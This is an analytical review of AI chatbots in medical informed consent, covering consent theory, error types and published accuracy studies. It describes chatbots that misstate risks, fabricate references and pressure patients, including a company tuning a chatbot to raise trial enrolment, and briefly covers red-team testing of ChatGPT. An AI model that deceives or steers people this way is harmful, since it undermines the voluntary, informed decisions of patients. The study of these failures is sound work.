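Suppose a chatbot falsely tells the arthritis patient that the trial drug has never caused a serious infection, and he would have refused had he known the truth. On Faden and Beauchamp's view, his consent is invalid because he misunderstands a fact central to his decision. A deal-breaker test extended to innocent errors gives the same result. For Millum and Bromwich, the answer depends on whose chatbot it was. If he used a general one at home, and the trial team had explained the risk clearly, his consent is valid because the team did not control his decision.

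If the team supplied the chatbot, this account could imply either that the man's consent is valid or that it is invalid. The case resembles that of the researcher who hides risk C, because the team knows the true infection risk and its own tool misstated it. But it also resembles honest ignorance, because nobody on the team knows what the man read. Once a nurse has read the false answer in a transcript, the team knows both the true risk and his mistake, and would be hiding the risk if it let him sign without correcting him.

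Faden and Beauchamp's stricter standard is the better guide for designing a tool, because a false belief harms the man's decision whoever caused it. It works less well for judging a researcher afterwards, because under it she would have acted without consent due to a conversation she could not have known about, on someone else's phone.

### Kinds of error

The table gives an example of each main kind of error that can affect consent. Several examples come from the cases above, in which people made the errors.

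| Kind of error | Example of an answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| False risk or benefit | "Headaches after a lumbar puncture are rare and trivial." | Up to a third of patients get a headache from the procedure, according to Millum and Bromwich. |
| Omitted alternative | An accurate account of vaginal birth, given to a woman with diabetes, that never mentions a planned caesarean | She may not know that she has a choice. |
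| False reassurance | "This spinal operation is no more serious than any other." | It carries a 1% risk of paralysis, and she stops asking. |
| Research presented as personal treatment | "You'll get whichever drug is best for you." | Chance decides which drug each participant gets. |
| Wrong statement about withdrawal or payment | "You'll have to change clinics if you leave." | He may refuse, or stay against his will. |
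| Hidden uncertainty | "The implant lasts twenty years." | Researchers have followed patients for only five. |
| Steering | "Most people who care about their families say yes." | It makes refusal feel selfish. |

Unlike the other errors, steering can occur in an answer that contains no factual mistake. In Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethical Considerations if AI Tools Are Used for Informed Consent*, the medical informatics researcher Adrian Zai warns that AI-written consent documents can tilt a reader's view of the risks and benefits by stressing some parts of a study and playing down others. Pressure harms voluntariness even if the person understands everything, whereas a false statement about an implant harms disclosure and understanding. The Common Rule treats pressure separately from its list of facts, by requiring researchers to minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

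Distinguishing false statements from pressure is useful because the remedies differ. A nurse can usually correct a false statement by supplying the right fact, if she reaches the person before they decide. She cannot correct pressure this way, and the person may instead need more time or a conversation with someone who does not mind whether they join the trial. Allen and colleagues note that a label saying "this is an AI" may not remove the influence of a humanlike chatbot, because manipulation does not always involve deception. They add that a drug company could program a chatbot to nudge people into its trial.

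Some errors do both kinds of harm. A false statement about withdrawal, for example, misinforms the man and makes him afraid to leave. Millum and Bromwich go further and treat all deception by the person seeking consent as a harm to voluntariness, because it is a way of controlling someone's decision. In practice, it is still worth asking whether a correction would be enough.

### Six answers about one trial

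Suppose the information sheet for the arthritis trial gives these facts. The trial will enrol 360 people. Each will be randomly assigned to take either the new drug or a placebo for 24 weeks, in addition to their usual tablets. In an earlier study, 60% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 45% on a placebo. At week 12, a doctor will use a needle to take a small piece of tissue from the knee. Participants will receive $40 for each visit, and anyone who leaves early will keep the money and their ordinary care.

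The man skims the sheet and puts six questions to the hospital's own chatbot. He believes the answers, nobody corrects them, and he signs.

He first asks how many people will take part, and the chatbot answers 400. The correct number is 360. Although the number of participants is on the Common Rule's list, it is very hard to imagine anyone joining a trial of 400 people but refusing one of 360, so the error is harmless and his consent is valid.

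He then asks whether the drug works. The chatbot replies that 60% of patients who took it in an earlier study improved, but leaves out that 45% improved on the placebo. The man probably thinks the drug helped 60 patients in every 100, when it seems to have helped about 15. The answer is true but misleading, and this matters because the expected benefit is one of the main reasons to join a trial. If the real figure would have made him refuse, his consent is invalid on Faden and Beauchamp's view. The team also has a problem under Millum and Bromwich's account, because it knows the placebo result and he would expect to hear it. The team can reply that the figure was on the sheet. That defence is reasonable if the sheet was clear, but weak if the team encouraged him to use the chatbot instead of reading it.

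When he asks whether anyone will do anything to his knee, the chatbot says that the trial involves only tablets and blood samples. This is the most serious of the six errors. He doesn't know that a doctor will put a needle into his joint, so he has not agreed to it, even on Millum and Bromwich's narrow account of what a participant must understand. His consent to the tablets and blood tests may well still be valid. He can consent to the needle at week 12 if the doctor explains it properly then, but if the doctor only points to the signed form, the procedure goes ahead without his consent.

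He next asks whether his consultant will choose his treatment, and the chatbot says the consultant will make sure he gets what suits him best. The man now thinks an expert will choose his treatment, when it will be assigned at random. Bioethicists call this the *therapeutic misconception*, mistaking research for care designed around the patient. If he would have refused had he known about the random assignment, his consent is probably invalid. Millum and Bromwich do not require participants to understand a study's purpose, but the team knows how it allocates treatment, and its chatbot has told him otherwise.

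He also asks the chatbot about money and gets the false answer that he must repay everything if he leaves before week 24. This makes the trial less attractive, but he signs anyway, so his consent to join is valid. After five visits, he wants to stop but believes that it would cost him $200. He stays because he fears a debt that doesn't exist, so his continued participation is no longer voluntary.

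Finally, he asks whether he should join. The chatbot replies that his consultant has worked on this treatment for years and that it would be a shame to waste the place. Suppose the claim about the consultant is true. The remark still puts pressure on the man, because he depends on this consultant for his care. One such remark probably leaves his consent valid, since human researchers may also use emotional language. That judgement would change if the chatbot repeated the point each time he hesitated, or if the company had tuned it to raise enrolment.

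A test that only marked each answer true or false would fail the harmless figure of 400, pass the misleading 60%, and probably not detect the pressure.

### A fair comparison with people

People make all these errors too. Spence reassured Canterbury's mother, and Montgomery's obstetrician kept quiet. Written forms also fail. Macklin and Shepherd argue in *Informed Consent and Standard of Care* that the consent forms for SUPPORT, a study sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health, were seriously flawed.

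In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) use failings like these to argue for chatbots. They cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a survey of Irish surgical interns, 57% had never had a formal explanation of the procedure from a senior colleague, and 73% had never taken consent under supervision. Allen, Earp and colleagues imagine a woman who discusses her sterilisation with a chatbot in the weeks before surgery, instead of the usual brief talk with a junior doctor. Her own doctor receives the transcript and confirms her consent on the day of surgery.

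They accept that hallucinations could have serious consequences for the validity of consent, and want formal tests before hospitals use such a tool. But they point out that human delegates also make mistakes, and that usually nobody can check what a junior doctor told a patient. A chatbot's transcripts would let developers find and correct errors, so the chatbot could eventually become more accurate than a human delegate. They conclude that where hospitals are allowed to delegate consent to junior doctors, chatbots would probably do the job better, and that professionals might one day have a duty to use them.

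The argument that current practice is poor is convincing, but the evidence in 2023 that chatbots are accurate was much weaker. It came from quizzes that patients took after using a consent tool, which measured what patients learned about the chosen topics, not whether every answer they read was true. One of those tools, a chatbot for genomic research, appears to be the one that the 2024 paper describes as running on fixed replies, so its results are little guide to the accuracy of LLMs. In the sample conversation in *Consent-GPT*, the chatbot's opening list of risks leaves out pain after the operation, and the patient hears about it only when she complains.

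A chatbot need not be free of error, since no nurse or doctor is. The right comparison depends on how the hospital would use the tool. If the chatbot would replace a conversation, researchers should compare it with that conversation. It would be unfair to compare a carefully tested chatbot with an exhausted junior doctor if the hospital could give patients twenty minutes with someone who knows the operation well. If the chatbot would be an extra, researchers should compare patients who have both with patients who have only the conversation. Some places rule out replacement. Allen and colleagues mention that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court found against a surgeon who had left part of the consent process to his assistant.

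Researchers should also count material errors per patient as well as per answer. Take some invented figures. A nurse answers two questions for each patient and makes a material error in 3% of her answers. A chatbot answers ten and makes one in 1%. If the errors are independent, the share of patients who get at least one is:

nurse: 1 − 0.97² ≈ 5.9%

chatbot: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The chatbot is three times as accurate per answer as the nurse, yet more of its patients receive a false answer. But the nurse may have left eight questions unanswered, and some of these could be material omissions. A fair study would therefore also check what patients believe when they sign the consent form.

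Such a study would have to record the human conversations, which hospitals and research teams rarely do now. Doctors who know they are being recorded may take more care, which would make them look more accurate than they usually are. The pattern of errors also matters. A nurse may notice that a patient looks puzzled and correct herself. If she has misunderstood the payment rules, only her own patients hear the mistake, whereas a chatbot working from the wrong rule may repeat it to every participant who asks.

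## How often do general chatbots get health questions wrong?

Published error rates for general chatbots range from about 5% to 50%, mainly because researchers asked very different questions and defined errors differently. The most quoted figures come from models that developers have since replaced.

### The most quoted figures

The 50% comes from a BMJ Open study by Tiller and colleagues (2026). In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They declined only two questions.

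According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a summary by the study's publisher, BMJ Group, the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They accept that this may have overstated the problem. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 50% figure for these hard questions to a patient who asks what happens during an MRI scan.

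The chatbots did much worse on open questions than on closed ones. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that half of the questions were closed, usually with one correct answer. The rest were open and typically asked for a list. About 32% of the answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. One likely reason is that a list has more chances to include an error. If each item had a 7% chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others, a list of five would contain at least one such item 30% of the time (1 − 0.93⁵). Almost everyone considering an operation or a trial asks an open question, "What are the risks?"

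Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used more ordinary questions, 222 of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I know if it's heartburn?" Between September and December 2024, they entered each question, with nothing added, on the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, though 15 of the Llama answers came from the slightly older Llama 3.0. Fifteen doctors then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

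The doctors marked an answer as problematic if it was worse than what a specialist would have written. They marked 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, with the other two chatbots in between. They marked 5.0% of Claude's answers, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe, meaning that some part of the answer could harm a patient who acted on it.

More than one chatbot suggested giving water to babies, which can kill a young infant. Llama was asked "Can I breastfeed after surgery?", a question a woman might easily ask before consenting to an operation. It replied that most anaesthetics and pain medications are safe. The doctor who read this objected that opioids taken by the mother can cause breathing problems in the baby.

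Other judgements are more debatable. One doctor faulted Llama for telling a person who wanted to lose weight to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories a day, because a cut of 750 can be too much for some women and for children. Only one doctor reviewed each answer, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed. Draelos and colleagues also left out questions that ask only for an explanation, because advice has more potential for harm. That excludes many consent questions, such as what "randomised" means.

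In October 2026, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) repeated a third figure, that chatbots get basic health questions wrong nearly 24% of the time. The figure comes from a week-long contest that Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ran at an American university in autumn 2024 and described in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* Thirty-four people submitted 212 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. Nine doctors divided the answers among themselves and rated the validity of each from 0 to 5. Answers rated 3, labelled "average", or higher counted as accurate, and 76% met that threshold.

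The contest is a poor guide to how often chatbots get basic health questions wrong. Some participants posed as doctors working on a simulated case, and others could try tasks such as reading a handwritten prescription. The organisers offered $1,000 for the best-rated answer and another $1,000 for the most harmful, which gave participants a reason to look for harmful ones. About two-thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better, with 85% of its answers accurate, but it gave only 26.

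### Why the rates differ

| Study | Models from | Questions | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | February 2025 | Worded to provoke bad advice | Could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Late 2024 | Typical web searches for advice | Below a specialist's standard | 22–43% |
| Draelos and colleagues | Late 2024 | The same | Could harm someone who acted on it | 5–13.5% |
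| Mingole and colleagues | Autumn 2024 | Written by contest entrants | Validity rated below 3 out of 5 | 24% |

The two middle rows describe the same answers. Claude gave problematic answers to about one question in five and unsafe answers to about one in twenty, so fewer than a quarter of its problematic answers were also unsafe. Either figure could be accurately reported as its failure rate, but neither measures the rate of material errors. For example, someone on a low income might turn down a trial because a chatbot wrongly said participants must pay for parking, even though that error is not unsafe.

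Counting omissions raises the error rate sharply. In the Draelos study, 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked an important fact or piece of advice. The doctors applied that label only to answers they had already marked as problematic, so at least four in five of Claude's problematic answers must have left something important out. Rates of false or outdated content varied far more. Llama's was over three times Claude's, although Claude was nearly as likely to leave something out. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a similar pattern for cancer tablets, where the answers of Copilot and Gemini were highly accurate but only moderately complete.

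The version of the chatbot also matters. Draelos and colleagues tested versions available to the public for free, but developers have often kept their strongest models for paying customers. None of these studies compared the free and paid versions of one chatbot on the same questions, so they can't show how much a subscription would have reduced the error rate.

Most of the studies also don't compare chatbots with humans. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often doctors give unsafe answers, but they think the rate is probably far below 5%, because a doctor knows the patient and has the medical record. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, one of the few studies to measure experts' errors, found that 17% of experts' answers to questions about weight-loss operations were wrong or missing key information, compared with 5% of the chatbots'. About 10% of the experts'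 answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with under 3% of the chatbots'. The models included GPT-3.5, which is very old. These experts may do better with patients they know, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a patient who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot would have gotten a correct one from an expert.

### What newer models have changed

Chatbots have improved a lot since these tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compares replies to typical health conversations from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, with replies from doctors who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors rated the model's replies higher. The model was also less likely than the doctors to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for needed details. OpenAI reports that this free model performs about as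 well on its hardest health tests as its slower "Thinking" models, so the gap between free and paid versions has narrowed.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations for possible factual errors. The share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%. With billions of health messages a week, those final rates would differ by a very large number of flagged responses.

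Developers now often report their results on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help. Doctors have listed what a good reply to each conversation should do, and a model's reply earns partial credit for how much of the list it covers. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026), a compilation from May, lists GPT-5 at 46.2 and GPT-5.4 at 48.1 out of 100. By October, according to AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 64.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 69.2.

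A score of 64 reflects how much credit the answers earned against lists of criteria, so it does not mean that 36% of them were wrong. If a patient asks whether he can drink alcohol while taking methotrexate, the list might give credit for mentioning liver damage, asking how much he drinks and advising him to check with his clinic. A reply that did only the first and last would lose marks even if everything in it was true. A reply can also give unsafe advice without losing marks. Draelos and colleagues point out that the original HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a doctor thought of it when writing the list for that question, and no list can cover every kind of bad advice.

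Test settings may also make the models look better than they are in ordinary use. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the highest score GPT-6 Astra achieved at any level of effort, meaning how much computing the model uses before answering. A patient using the default setting may get a weaker answer.

The bigger difficulty is that current tests have moved away from patients. *InclusionMed (2026)*, a project that compares medical benchmarks, reviewed 388 candidates, kept five, and tested 22 models on them in November. It dropped the original HealthBench because the scores no longer separated the models well, and three tests of medical knowledge because models already had near-maximum scores. The five it kept cover the work of clinicians, researchers and administrators, and none focuses mainly on patients or the public. On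 HealthBench Professional, the ten best models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. That is encouraging for a tool that explains things, though good communication does not guarantee accurate facts.

Independent tests of recent consumer chatbots are small and tend to cover a single condition. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, from November 2026, reports a test of four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no inaccurate or misleading statements, while Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four answers that contained at least one. The reviewers found no potentially harmful advice from any of the chatbots. With so few questions, however, a chatbot that erred in a fifth of its answers would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right.

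Other recent results are less reassuring. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a September 2026 study of mouth ulcers, put 30 questions to five chatbots. Reviewers judged 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe, including five they considered minor. Chatbots also still invent references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated between 18% and 50% of its references, depending on the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

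A new version of a chatbot is not always better than the last. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and engineers wrote prompts meant to expose faults. GPT-4 gave inappropriate answers to 16% of them, and its successor GPT-4o to 20.4%. About a fifth of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately got inappropriate answers from later versions.

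The rates from 2024 and early 2025 should therefore not be quoted as the error rates of today's chatbots. Today's rates on ordinary questions are very probably lower, but how much lower is uncertain because the new figures mostly measure something else. The most useful next step would be inexpensive. Doctors could judge the current free chatbots' answers to the 222 Draelos questions by the same rules.

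### When people do the asking

In most of these tests, a researcher typed a complete question and an expert read the whole answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had ordinary people do both. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

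When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

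Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. But a lot also went wrong in the conversations themselves. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

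Users also often failed to use correct information from the models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users gave one in their final answers. A typical conversation contained about two suggestions, only a third of suggestions were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, one got correct advice from the model to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

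The arthritis patient could have the same problem. When he asks whether he will need a new clinic if he drops out of the trial, he may not think to mention that he was a patient at his current clinic for years before the trial began. If the chatbot bases its answer on private research sites, where some participants have no other connection to the clinic, the answer could be wrong for him even though it is accurate for those participants.

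The task was artificial because participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone making a real decision would probably read more carefully and ask more questions. The models tested are also old. OpenAI's doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at asking for missing details, which addresses one of the main faults in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using those models will do better.

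One study found that models' scores on 236 medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did on the same conditions with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Using another LLM to play the patient didn't solve the problem, because the simulated patients did better than real people and often struggled with different cases. A high HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a patient will reach the right conclusion.

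A chatbot designed to interview people may avoid some of these failures. Google's AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history before offering possible diagnoses. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a trial with 98 real patients who had booked urgent appointments in 2025. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons. They recorded one hallucination and added a clarification in five cases. AMIE is a specialised tool and was supervised, so these numbers don't apply to a general chatbot on someone's phone.

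### Do warning labels help?

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but their answers rarely sound doubtful. Tiller and colleagues found that the five chatbots wrote with consistent confidence and few caveats. One of Bean's participants explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on whether users notice false answers. It separates being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, because a person can do any one of these without the others. For example, someone may doubt what a chatbot told them about a drug and still take the drug. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT notice did not change how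 far medical students followed ChatGPT's advice on a diagnosis. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they had read.

Warnings may even backfire. *The Transparency Trap (2026)*, an exploratory study of disclaimers in medicine and finance, raises the possibility that people stop noticing a message they see under every answer, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both effects are plausible, but there is still little evidence that they happen with health chatbots.

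Measures that make answers easier to check have worked better. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Citations help only if they are real, so the fabricated references in the rosacea study are more serious than they might appear.

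Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three areas. The arthritis patient could be given a similar notice, saying that the chatbot has not seen his trial's documents and may be wrong about payments, visits and leaving early. He would then know which sentence to check and have a reason to open the information sheet. Nobody has yet shown that this would work for consent. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared different kinds of content, so we do not know whether people check an answer about surgery more carefully than one about a train timetable.

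## How accurate are chatbots used in consent?

Researchers have rarely tested chatbots during consent itself. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, found 33 studies of AI and consent to treatment published since 2020. In 18 of them, chatbots answered common questions about a procedure, and in ten they wrote or simplified consent documents. Only five studied AI that helped to obtain someone's consent. The review came out in September 2026, but its search dates from February 2025, so most of the chatbots it covers are old versions of ChatGPT.

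### What "high accuracy" rests on

Dababneh and colleagues conclude that language models explain procedures with high accuracy, citing three studies. One was a qualitative assessment of GPT-4's answers to 8 questions about tummy tucks. In another, 13 of GPT-3.5's 14 answers about prostate surgery were accurate, though only 11 matched the leaflet that British urologists give patients. In the third, two radiologists gave GPT-4's answers to 25 questions about complications 104 and 109 points out of 125. These results are good, but with so few questions the true error rate is uncertain. One wrong answer in 14 is compatible with a rate from under 1% to about a third.

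In a larger and more informative study from the review, Stroop and colleagues asked ChatGPT 139 questions about spinal surgery. Only 1.3% of the answers contained serious medical errors, but 31% were too general, and all the answers together covered just 48% of the content of the standard consent form. Other studies found gaps in the information that courts care about most. In a test on eye surgery, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both left out information on adverse events. In one on chest surgery, ChatGPT's inadequate answers were mainly about symptoms and surgical complications.

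The review also reports that accuracy improved by 47% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure comes from a study in which the average score rose from 1.9 to 2.8 out of 5, so GPT-4 still scored below the middle of the scale.

Dababneh and colleagues could not pool the results into a single error rate. Pooling requires studies that measure the same thing in the same way, and only two reported accuracy in a comparable form. The one outcome that enough studies shared was reading difficulty, expressed as the US school grade a reader needs. Five studies reported it, and Dababneh and colleagues used a standard statistic, I², to check how well they agreed:

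I² = (Q − df) / Q = (203.06 − 4) / 203.06 ≈ 98%

Q measures how far the studies' results lie from their combined average, giving more weight to precise studies. df is the number of studies minus one, which is roughly what Q would be if the results differed only by chance. A value of 98% means that nearly all the variation came from real differences between the studies, such as the specialty, model or prompt wording. An average would have hidden those differences. Reading difficulty is also no guide to whether a text is true.

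### Early tests of forms and scripted answers

*Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations of the risks, benefits and alternatives of six operations with 30 that surgeons had written for real consent forms at a San Francisco hospital. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, generated its six texts in May 2023. Reviewers who did not know the source of each text scored it from 0 (incorrect) to 3 (complete). ChatGPT averaged 2.2 overall and the surgeons 1.6. Both averaged 1.7 on risks, but ChatGPT scored higher on benefits and alternatives.

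The reviewers found inaccuracies in three of the surgeons' texts and none of ChatGPT's. However, if ChatGPT made an error in one text in ten, as the surgeons did, there would be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that six of its texts contained no errors. Some surgeons wrote only that they had discussed the risks with the patient, so a patient whose form scored low may still have been told about them.

In their review, Dababneh and colleagues mistakenly swap Decker and colleagues' scores, giving the surgeons the higher one, and report no significant difference. They also reverse a result from *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release* (Brock, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), which compared ChatGPT's text about this hand operation with an established leaflet. ChatGPT's text scored higher for quality (71 against 62 out of 80) but required about five more years of schooling to read,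 not five fewer as the review's table shows.

The chatbot Rumi was an early attempt to replace the consent form with a conversation. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) had it take people through the form for an online survey about social media and answer their questions. Rumi was closer to a scripted tool, though they describe it as AI-powered. The team wrote answers to more than 200 likely questions, used GPT-3 to produce alternative wordings, and checked all of them by hand. They chose this design because a model that composed its own answers might get facts wrong.

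Half of the 238 participants used Rumi and half read the form without it. Rumi's users got 61% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 46% for the others, though they also spent nearly eight minutes on the process, while the others spent just over one. Rumi answered 389 of its users' 449 questions, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of those replies were correct. Even a reply that a person has checked can mislead if the program matches it to the wrong question.

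Later researchers used language models that compose answers during the conversation. They gave the models hospital documents and tested them with patients about to have a procedure. Studies of written consent forms have also begun to include patients. According to Carey's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value*, researchers at an Ankara hospital found that forms written by ChatGPT may help patients understand complex radiology procedures if experts supervise the writing.

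### Trials with patients

Dababneh and colleagues count three randomised trials in their text but list four in a table. The trial left out of the count, by Jayakumar and colleagues, compared an AI-enabled decision aid for knee arthritis with ordinary educational material. The review cites this trial in its discussion as evidence that patients understood more, but never describes its results. The trial dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The other three all tested an LLM, ChatGPT.

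The best evidence on patients' understanding comes from Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography*. They randomly assigned patients awaiting their first coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, to conventional consent or to a version of ChatGPT they call "chatGPT3", which patients could ask questions. The groups were equally satisfied, but the chatbot group did significantly better on a questionnaire about the risks.

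That is stronger evidence than patients' own impressions of how much they understood. However, Aydin and colleagues assessed the two methods with questionnaires on satisfaction and risks, which didn't measure whether ChatGPT's answers were true. Goldschmitt and colleagues describe the chatbot's version of consent as equally accurate, but good scores on a risk questionnaire can't establish that.

The vasectomy trial was much smaller. In *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025) randomised 18 patients, nine to ChatGPT plus the standard consultation and nine to the consultation alone. Clinicians rated the ChatGPT group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 and the other group's at 6.7. Consultations took 7.7 minutes on average with ChatGPT and 10.6 without, not counting the time patients spent with the chatbot.

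The trial had nine patients in each group, and both results were close to the usual threshold for significance, so a few different patients could have changed the conclusion. Its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Utility of ChatGPT in pre vasectomy counselling in an office based setting*, lists a planned enrolment of 40 and a non-randomised allocation. Chung and colleagues call the practice safe in their title, but they describe collecting data only on the length of visits, the number of questions and people's ratings. A clinician's impression is also a poor test of understanding, because a patient who has learned the right vocabulary from a chatbot may sound better informed than he is.

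In a pilot trial summarised in a review by Dababneh and colleagues, Gan and colleagues tested ChatGPT-assisted consent for knee replacement. Patients in the ChatGPT group scored 10.5 on a 21-point anxiety scale after consent, compared with 12.8 in the conventional group. They were still less anxious on the fifth day after surgery (8.3 against 10.7) and were more satisfied with the education they had received. The review gives no results on understanding or wrong answers. Lower anxiety is welcome, but it is ambiguous evidence about consent, because false reassurance, such as telling patients that knee implants never become infected, would probably lower anxiety too.

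The last of the five studies involved no real decision. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent* (Teasdale and colleagues, 2024), 86 people, some of them medical staff, took part in a simulated consultation with ChatGPT. According to Dababneh and colleagues, 71% felt informed enough to decide and 57% would recommend the process.

A larger randomised study, which the review does not include, is *Evaluation of a Retrieval‑Augmented Generation‑Powered Chatbot for Pre‑CT Informed Consent* (Busch, Kaibel and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 86 patients in Germany to a physician or to a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with information sheets about CT scans. Before seeing a physician, patients in the chatbot group rated how well informed they felt, so the ratings compare the chatbot alone with the physician alone. The averages were almost identical, at 8.8 and 8.9 out of 10. The physician's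 consultation then took a median of 120 seconds for patients who had used the chatbot and 195 seconds for the others.

The chatbot did worse at relieving worry. On a ten-point question about remaining concerns, where higher scores meant fewer concerns, its users averaged 6.5 and the physician group 8.3. This need not contradict Gan's result, because Busch's patients answered before they had spoken to a physician. In a 2026 trial with prostate cancer patients in Shanghai, a chatbot used before surgery reduced anxiety and clinicians' workload, according to The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*.

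Two radiologists also reviewed the 43 chatbot conversations in the CT study, but they rated each conversation as a whole and did not count wrong answers. Both gave every conversation the top mark for scientific evidence, so their ratings can't be used to tell an excellent conversation from one with a single false sentence about contrast dye. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on patients' own ratings and recommend proper comprehension tests in future.

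### Hip replacement, with and without the hospital's document

Donner et al. (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, counted wrong answers. Between May and July 2024, they studied 36 patients awaiting a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The first 12 to enrol had an ordinary consent session with a physician. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered the questions of the next 12. It also answered the questions of the last 12, but with an internal hospital document about the operation and the care around it.

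All the patients read the information sheet and listened to a physician explain the operation and its risks before asking questions. In the chatbot groups, the physician typed in each question exactly as asked and read the reply aloud word for word. For the last group, the physician also told ChatGPT to use only the hospital's document.

Physicians checked all 91 replies against German guidelines and the hospital's own procedures. They found hallucinations in 15 of the 39 replies from ChatGPT alone (38%) and in 5 of the 52 it gave with the document (10%). The average completeness score rose from 3.7 to 4.6 out of 5 with the document.

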